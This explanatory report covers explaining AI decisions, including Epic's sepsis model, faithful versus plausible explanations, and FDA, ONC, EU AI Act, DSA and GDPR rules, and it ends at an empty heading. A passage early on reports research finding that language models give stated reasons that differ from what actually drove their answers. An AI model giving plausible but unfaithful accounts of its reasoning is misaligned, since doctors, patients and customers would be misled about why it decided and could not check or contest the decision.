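# Explaining AI decisions in diagnosis and product recommendation: what is required and what can honestly be delivered

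## What an explanation of an AI decision can be asked to do

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a computer system gave a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or the product at the top of a list. Doctors, patients, customers and regulators ask for these explanations, and software makers supply them in many forms, from a coloured overlay on an X-ray to a sentence under a product photograph. The research field, called explainable AI or interpretability, has no agreed definition of its subject. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed the literature and found the motives for wanting interpretable systems "diverse and occasionally discordant".

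A hospital program might estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. An online shop might recommend a stove to a camper and add a line about why it suits her. Both kinds of system are already in use. Epic Systems, an American maker of medical records software, sells the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Amazon's Help Me Decide button picks one of several similar products for a shopper and gives a written reason for the choice.

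### How the systems reach an output

A trained predictor starts as a formula with adjustable numbers. Its developers use the records of past patients with known outcomes to adjust the numbers until the formula's estimates fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input $x_i$ (a pulse rate, a laboratory value, a drug order) by a weight $w_i$, adds the products to a constant to get $z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, and converts the sum into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The second version, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small flow charts that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds their outputs to get the final score.

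Anyone could work through the regression by hand if Epic published the weights, but the model is proprietary. Trees are harder to follow because one blood pressure reading may enter many of the flow charts, and how much it counts in each depends on the patient's other readings, so no single line in the program gives the weight of blood pressure.

A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders items for a user, often learns a list of numbers for each customer and another for each product from past clicks and purchases. It estimates a customer's interest in a product from how well the two lists match. The shop then sorts its products by a ranking objective, the quantity it wants to maximise, which may be clicks, purchases or profit. The learned numbers are unlabelled, and none of them stands for "cooks in cold weather", even if together they lead the system to recommend a winter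 stove to people who do.

Language models write text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment, picking one, and repeating the process with the longer text. They produce both a diagnosis and the reasons given for it this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the model's computation runs through many components at once, often along several redundant routes, so a single narrative can capture at most one of them. The direct evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models. Still, experimenters have repeatedly found language models giving reasons other than the ones that influenced their answers, so we cannot assume that the stated reasons describe the computation.

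### Two questions in the word "why"

Someone who asks why a system flagged sepsis may want to know what in the patient's body points to sepsis, or which inputs moved the system's score and how. Medical knowledge can be enough to answer the first question, but the second requires facts about the software. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers systems that handle images and text together, makes the same distinction, noting that a correct argument for solving a task exists independently of how any model solved it.

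The first Epic model shows how much the two answers can differ. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well the model's scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, across 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over whole stays, but 0.62 when they counted only the scores from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Jenna Wiens,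 a member of the research team, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

Part of that fall came from the record holding less data early in a stay. A simple comparison model that Kamran and colleagues built without clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, which suggests that the orders explain some of the Epic model's loss, and thin data and harder cases explain the rest. The study also covered only one medical centre. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that organisations with other workflows had published on the model's benefits for patients. The model may well benefit patients, but that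 doesn't show which inputs produced its scores.

Suppose a patient has a fever, a racing pulse and falling blood pressure. Her doctor orders antibiotics at 11:40, and at noon her sepsis score crosses the alert threshold. A note beside the alert reads, "High risk because of temperature, heart rate and blood pressure." Those are good medical reasons to think sepsis is likely. But if the antibiotic order pushed the score over the threshold, the note is wrong about why the system raised the alert. The doctor would then take the note as an independent second opinion, when the alert was triggered by the doctor's own suspicion.

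Epic's second version seems largely free of this fault. Wong and colleagues tested it in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, which fell slightly to 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the sepsis. Better inputs make the two answers agree more often, but the answers remain distinct.

The same distinction applies to the stove. It may suit the camper because it lights in the cold and holds a family-sized pot, while the shop may have put it first because customers with similar histories bought it, or because it earns the shop more. Amazon says Help Me Decide gives reasons that cover product features, customer reviews and the fit with earlier purchases. Features and reviews help show whether the product is good. Earlier purchases could help explain why the system picked it, but only if they affected the ranking.

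### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

The standard names for the difference come from research on language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an interpretation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A faithful explanation therefore correctly reports what caused the system's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as the note about temperature and heart rate was. "Risk rose because someone ordered antibiotics at 11:40" would have been faithful but would have given a doctor little insight.

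Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's persuasiveness with its faithfulness to the model. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons she takes to be the computer's own. If the reasons are persuasive but false, she is worse off than with no reasons. Many evaluations ignore their further conclusion that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

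*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared language models on two reasoning tasks and found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to score higher on a causal test of faithfulness. Another language model graded plausibility. The sample was small, as the paper cautions, and a tendency across models does not show that the particular explanation a doctor is reading is faithful. There is little direct evidence from medicine. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the instruments for grading language models' clinical reasoning and found that nearly all of them grade the reasoning as written. The review found one clinical study that removed the stated reasons to test whether the answer depended on them, and that study used multiple-choice questions. It was a narrative review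 with a single screener, so it may have missed others.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. It can leave out everything else. Even this standard is hard to meet, because an explanation short enough to read simplifies the model, and the simplification will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task, or for patients similar to the one being diagnosed. How to measure the degree of faithfulness is still unsolved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on various indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models.

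A post-hoc explanation is an account produced after the output, either by a separate method or by the system itself. The term doesn't imply that the account is true. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanations, which provide other information about the model. His examples include written reasons, highlighted image regions and similar past cases ("this tumour resembles these others"). Developers like these explanations because they can add them to an opaque model without making it less accurate. Some are fairly faithful to the model's computation, but others are faithful only by luck. For example, when developers train a second program to imitate the reasons that people write, nothing in that training ties the text to the first program's computation. People often give post-hoc explanations of their own decisions, and Lipton warns that these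 can mislead. Admissions officers, for instance, have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis was race or gender. A developer who tunes explanations until users like them may likewise build a system that gives misleading reasons, whether or not the developer means to.

A model simple enough to be read directly, with its own workings serving as the explanation, still needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg treat readability as a claim that needs proof like any other.

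### One output or the whole model

Explanations also differ in scope. One may cover a single output (why this patient scored 40 at noon) or the whole model (what generally raises and lowers scores), and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) adds the training algorithm as a third possibility. Explanations of a single output and of the whole model are similar for a logistic regression, which applies the same weights to every patient, but they differ more for boosted trees or a neural network. A common technique fits a small, simple model to the large one's behaviour around a single case, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) stresses that this approximation is accurate only for that "slice" of the model's behaviour. Lipton gives the example of an image in which moving one pixel may produce a very different map of influential regions.

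It can be a mistake to infer the reasons for a single decision from a model's overall behavior, or the reverse. Lactate may be the most influential input across a hospital but irrelevant to a patient whose lactate nobody measured. And a doctor who has read twenty accurate explanations of single alerts may still not know how the model treats patients on dialysis.

### What people want reasons for

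It is more useful to ask what a person intends to do with an explanation than whether it creates trust, as many papers say it does. Lipton argues that if trust means confidence in a model's performance, good accuracy figures should provide it and explanations would serve no purpose.

**Checking an output.** A doctor who receives a sepsis alert has to decide whether to act on it. Wong and colleagues found that, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the hospital visits flagged by the second version of Epic's sepsis model involved sepsis, so she has good reason to check. She needs to know which facts produced the score so she can compare them with what she already knows. An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer, can still help her. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer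 is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions.

**Contesting the decision.** A patient or customer who thinks an output is wrong, and who may have a legal right to challenge it, needs more than a hint about its reliability. Lipton argues that the explanation must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision once they have. "Your record shows a lactate of 4.1" is such a claim, because the sample may have been another patient's. The explanation must also be faithful, because refuting a reason that played no part in the output would not change it.

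Someone who wants to change an outcome needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. Such an explanation can describe the model correctly and still be useless as advice. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve a credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. The sepsis case is worse. If a drug order raises the score, withholding the drug would lower it without making the patient any safer.

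To find faults in a system, developers and hospital safety teams need patterns over many cases, including patterns that reflect badly on the system. Kamran and colleagues found the weakness in Epic's first model by sorting thousands of scores according to when clinicians placed their orders. A single explanation that mentioned antibiotics might not have seemed suspicious, since doctors associate antibiotics with sepsis.

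**Consenting to treatment.** A patient deciding whether to accept a treatment mostly needs to know why the diagnosis is right, how sure the doctor is and what the alternatives are. A table of model weights would not help. But if the doctor's confidence rests largely on the model's score, the medical reasons alone mislead the patient about what he is agreeing to, so he also needs to know about the score and how often it is wrong.

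The person who gives the explanation has purposes too. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the uses of human explanation, along with learning, teaching, checking another's understanding and assigning blame. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer. Amazon's announcement describes Help Me Decide as "giving you confidence in your purchase decision". A sentence about the stove can give the camper that confidence without explaining why the shop put that stove first.

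## What the law requires to be explained about a diagnosis

Most of the information that the law requires about diagnostic software goes to the doctors and hospitals that use it, and very little goes to patients. In the United States, makers also have a commercial reason to explain their software, because it is exempt from regulation as a medical device if a doctor can check the basis of its advice and it meets three other conditions. European Union law has no such exemption. It will require makers of high-risk AI systems to help users interpret an output, but for medical devices that duty starts only in August 2028.

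### The American exemption for software that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, so the maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
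2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health care professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or supports such recommendations.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

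The criterion on images and signals excludes much medical AI from the exemption, however well its output is explained. A program that looks for tumours on a scan or reads an electrocardiogram is a device. Repeated measurements can also count as a pattern. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, classes a single blood glucose result as medical information but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

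Only the independent-review criterion concerns explanation, and Congress did not specify how much a doctor needs to see. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) asks whether the standard is workable and whether such software can explain itself in terms a doctor can understand. FDA interpreted the criterion in 2022 guidance, which it revised in January 2026. A law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions the statute did not support and so held back innovation. FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026)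 calls unusual for changes of that size.

The guidance is not binding. A maker can choose another method, provided a doctor can still review the basis of the advice.

### What FDA recommends that makers disclose

FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the program's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. The maker should list the inputs in plain language and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality of data the program needs. The maker should also describe the method (an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning, for example), the data used to develop it and the results of validation studies, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the data represent her patients. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. FDA applies these recommendations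 to both simple and complex programs, including those whose makers keep the algorithm secret.

Most of this information would be the same for every patient, but one of FDA's examples also concerns what influenced a particular output. In that example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The maker states its purpose, users and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. FDA still classes the program as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, and she lacks the details she would need to judge whether the results apply to other patients. She also has nothing to help her understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations", which general information about the program would not explain.

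FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 it said that a specific output, including a risk score for a named disease, went beyond supporting a professional's judgement and so failed the criterion on recommendations. The agency still reads the statute this way, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may therefore name one antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, and FDA could change this enforcement policy.

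Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify. FDA reasons that a hurried doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The new leniency covers a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA also accepts estimates of death and complications 90 days after a lung transplant, but gives no cut-off between one day and 90.

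The exemption excludes decision support for patients and caregivers. FDA classes this software as a device and refers makers to its other policies, under which it does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. The guidance does not cover what a symptom checker should explain to its users.

### A sepsis score and a language-model adviser

FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional, because the software gives a specific diagnostic output to support an urgent decision. A sepsis score based on regression would still be a device even if its maker published every weight.

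FDA might not enforce its rules against a sepsis score used for less urgent predictions. Suppose a surgeon uses a few single results from a patient's record to calculate such a score a month before a planned bowel operation, estimating the risk of sepsis in the 90 days afterwards. This resembles FDA's transplant example, so its leniency on single outputs would probably apply if the score's maker also met the independent-review criterion.

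Now suppose doctors at the same hospital consult a language model about puzzling but stable patients. A doctor types a summary, and the program returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses with reasons. The FDA accepts ranked lists. The following paperwork would plausibly satisfy the independent-review criterion for each program.

| What FDA recommends | Sepsis estimate before surgery | Language-model adviser |
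|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | For surgeons planning bowel operations in adults, with a warning against use on patients who are already ill | For hospital doctors considering non-urgent diagnoses in adults |
| Inputs | Age, diabetes, blood albumin and type of operation, with the maximum age of each result | The typed summary and any named fields from the record, with a list of what a summary must contain |
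| Method, data and validation | A regression, the hospitals that supplied the records, and results from separate hospitals, broken down by patient group | How the model searches a dated collection of guidelines, and studies of its accuracy on comparable patients |
| Facts about this patient | The inputs that raised or lowered the estimate, and a notice that the albumin result is missing | The guideline passages, the findings that match or conflict with them, and the findings that are missing |

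The adviser's maker has the harder job, because users can type an urgent question into a text box as easily as a routine one, and a sentence in the manual may not be enough to keep the program out of emergencies. The maker would also struggle to describe the huge body of text behind a general language model well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents her patients. FDA also continues to oversee any program that makes a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources".

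Basing the adviser's recommendations on published guidelines addresses much of this, provided the doctor can read them. In another of FDA's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments fails because the doctor cannot see the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, and the program does not identify which studies best match the patient.

With these documents the doctor could check whether a suggested diagnosis fits the guideline, but not whether the program used the guideline to reach it. The model may have ranked a blood clot in the lung first because her summary mentioned that she suspected one, and only then found a guideline passage that supports it. The FDA does not specify whether the "basis" she must be able to review is the medical grounds for a recommendation or what led the software to make it. The two are the same only when a program applies a guideline by fixed rules.

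### The disclosure rule for medical records software, and its repeal

The rules for medical records software also gave American hospitals a right to information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for this software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 99% reported having it in 2024. ONC (2024) added requirements for decision-support tools in a rule known as HTI-1.

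The rule covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That definition is broad enough to include both the sepsis score and the language-model adviser. Developers of certified software did not have to offer such tools, but those that offered them had to apply risk management to them and, from January 2025, give users a set of facts called "source attributes".

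Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 source attributes. They covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed. Users had to get them in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to use the new right by saying "show me the source attributes!" to their hospital's leaders and software developers.

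The source attributes described the tool as a whole, so a doctor could not use them to learn why one patient's score had crossed the alert threshold. They might not have exposed the fault in Epic's first sepsis model either, which used antibiotic orders as an input. Among the inputs that developers had to disclose, the HIMSS list specifically names demographic, social and health-status data, and antibiotic orders fall into none of these categories.

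ONC has now repealed the requirements. It proposed this in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments and that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rules as they were. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. However, the final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source-attribute requirements and the risk-management duties for predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

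National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. That is a good reason not to expect a busy doctor to read 31 facts about each tool, but a weaker reason to abolish the disclosures, because a hospital committee choosing between two sepsis scores could use them even if few doctors did. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports a related objection from hospitals and clinicians that, without standard disclosures, they have to vet the tools themselves.

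Developers may keep publishing the information, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. National Law Review also advises makers of predictive tools to check their remaining obligations under FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. ONC has left open the possibility of returning to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

### European rules for makers, hospitals and patients

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires manufacturers to supply instructions that cover a device's purpose, intended users and patients, performance and remaining risks. A manufacturer can meet this requirement without explaining any individual output. Under the same regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in risk class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it before sale.

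That classification determines how the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it needs an outside assessment before sale and is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the medical device regulations. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because of Annex I.

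Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the deployer, here the hospital, can interpret an output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The maker of a system without that ability therefore appears to have nothing to describe.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. A doctor may benefit from both articles, but neither entitles a patient to an explanation.

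Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", and diagnosis is not on that list. So it gives no right to an explanation to a patient whose hospital used software to read her scan or estimate her risk of sepsis. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them has the same limit.

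Annex III does list systems for triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public health services and setting health insurance prices. A patient whom a program put at the back of an emergency queue could therefore invoke Article 86. A sepsis score might also count if its maker intended it for triage in an emergency department. EU data protection law gives a separate right over some fully automated decisions, but a doctor usually makes the final diagnosis.

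None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies to diagnostic devices yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is less clear whether someone could use it before December 2027.

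The current versions of Articles 13 and 14 may never apply to diagnostic devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the medical device regulations to a part of Annex I where those articles do not apply directly.

### Whether the stated reasons have to be faithful

None of these laws expressly requires an explanation to be faithful or sets a test of faithfulness. FDA comes closest when it faults the mammogram program for not revealing its key variables. If an antibiotic order had raised the score but the maker named temperature and heart rate as the key variables, the doctor would not be getting what FDA describes.

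But FDA suggests only usability testing for explanations, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether it is faithful to how the software reached its output. Because exempt software is not a device, its maker can decide that the software meets the exemption criteria and sell it without FDA checking first.

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret an output correctly, which may call for more explanation. A radiologist whose heat map marks the wrong part of an image can hardly interpret the result correctly. Yet a maker could read the requirement more narrowly and explain only that a score of 40 corresponds to a certain risk of sepsis.

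Article 86 requires an account of the system's role in the decision. A hospital could truthfully answer that the score prompted a blood test and that the doctor diagnosed sepsis from the result. This would explain how the hospital reached the diagnosis, but not how the system produced the score.

American law also forbids false or misleading labelling of medical devices, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation forbids claims that mislead users or patients about a device's performance. Either ban might cover a false note beside a sepsis alert, if a regulator treated the note as labelling or as a claim about performance. The American ban does not apply to software that qualifies for the exemption, even though the exemption depends on giving doctors a basis they can review.

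## What the law requires to be explained about recommendations and refusals to customers

A customer shown a recommended product usually has a right only to general information about how the platform ranks products. If an automated system refuses her credit or a phone contract, she may have a right to the reasons for that decision. The reasons she is given must be the actual reasons for the refusal. The laws on diagnostic software do not expressly state this requirement.

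Suppose the camper finds the winter stove at the top of an online marketplace's list. She asks to pay in instalments, and an automated credit check turns her down. The law requires the marketplace to explain very little about why the stove ranked first, but it gives her much stronger rights over the credit refusal.

### What a platform must tell everyone

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms, which are services that store users' material and show it to the public. A marketplace where outside sellers list stoves is a platform, but a shop that sells only its own stock is not. Small companies are exempt from Articles 26 and 27.

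Article 27 requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions. The terms must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have for changing the parameters. They must also explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, but the platform writes one set of terms for everybody, so this may not give users a right to an individual reason. A platform could meet the duty by writing "We order products by price, sales, delivery time and your earlier purchases" and adding a line on why some of these count for more, without explaining why a particular camper saw a particular stove.

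Advertisements require a more individual explanation than unpaid recommendations, which don't each need a note. Under Article 26, the platform must label each advertisement, name the advertiser and give meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who would see it. The camper might learn that she saw an advertisement for a tent because she lives in Lyon and had searched for sleeping bags.

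Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or preferences. The camper could use this option as a rough check, though it doesn't explain anything by itself. If the stove drops from first place to fortieth when she switches profiling off, her profile probably affected its position. She can't be sure, because the platform may use quite different criteria for the version without profiling.

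The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, also requires companies that let consumers search for products from different sellers to disclose the main parameters behind the ranking and their relative importance. Consumers must be able to reach this information easily from the results page. A company can keep the details of its algorithm secret and need not tailor the description to each search, but it must disclose when a seller has paid for a higher position. If the marketplace's own profit is one of the main parameters, these rules appear to require it to disclose that too.

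Sellers have a parallel right under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which also requires search engines to publish their main ranking parameters. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. In April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU, the body that represents national governments, suggested keeping the article on ranking indefinitely, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

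### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

So far regulators have focused more on the harm that platforms may do than on how well they explain their rankings. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, was for deceptive blue checkmarks, an inaccessible advertising repository and barriers for researchers. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) analyses the first two findings. The Commission also accepted binding commitments on advertising transparency from TikTok at the same time, as *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (BEUC, 2025) reports.

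Two later actions, both about risk, involved recommender systems. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover how the company manages the risks of these systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management*. In February it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design is addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejects the finding, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* notes.

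The Commission has come closest to enforcing the duty to explain rankings in its cases against Temu and AliExpress. The proceedings it opened against Temu in October 2024 covered the Article 27 duty to disclose the main parameters of recommender systems. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from AliExpress on the transparency of its recommender systems. The later decisions against both companies concerned illegal goods. The Commission fined Temu 200 million euros in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. It found similar faults at AliExpress and gave the company until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*.

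Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8* reports that Ireland's media regulator opened two investigations into Meta in May 2026. The regulator is examining whether Facebook and Instagram users can easily select and change their recommender system, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the two apps manipulate users away from feeds that don't use profiling. Both questions concern users' choices, so the investigations are unlikely to reveal whether a platform's published parameters differ from the ones it uses.

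### Whether the rules cover AI shopping assistants

The DSA defines a recommender system as any wholly or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its interface. It has no rule specifically for AI shopping assistants, but an assistant inside a marketplace that picks one stove out of five appears to fit this definition, so the marketplace should describe the assistant's main parameters in its terms. The consumer-law duty probably applies too, because it covers searches by keyword, phrase "or other input" and defines ranking regardless of the technology used.

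A general chatbot that suggests stoves from many shops is harder to classify, because it writes its answer for one person and it is doubtful whether that counts as showing material to the public. If the chatbot counts as a search engine instead, neither Article 27 nor the consumer-law duty covers it. The duty to publish ranking parameters then comes from the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which the Commission wants to repeal.

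None of these rules requires a marketplace to give a reason for an individual suggestion. If its assistant gives one, the general ban on misleading commercial practices applies. Citing the stove's performance in the cold might breach that ban if the assistant chose the stove because of a seller's payment.

### The refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated refusals. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect; recommending a product such as a stove would rarely have one. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent,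 the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a customer's contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. CK had received a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting".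 In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score.

That decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already disclosed enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

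The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal rated her a bad risk for payments of 10 euros a month. The "equal weighting" explanation therefore described, at best, a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The CJEU received the case in 2022 and paused it until it had decided a related one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In 2023 it held in the SCHUFA case that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. A credit agency can therefore owe a customer an explanation even if another company refused her.

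On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press summary, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used the data. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complicated.

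The CJEU reasoned that handing over the formula would not be enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible. A formula may well be the most faithful account, since anyone with the inputs could use it to reproduce the score, but CK could hardly have used it to argue with the agency. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual profiling had produced a different result from the "equal weighting" the company had described.

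A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by invoking trade secrets. If it thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. CK may still see only part of the material, in which case the authority or court would know more than she does about whether her explanation is true.

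### The dispute over a right to explanation, and the plans for Article 22

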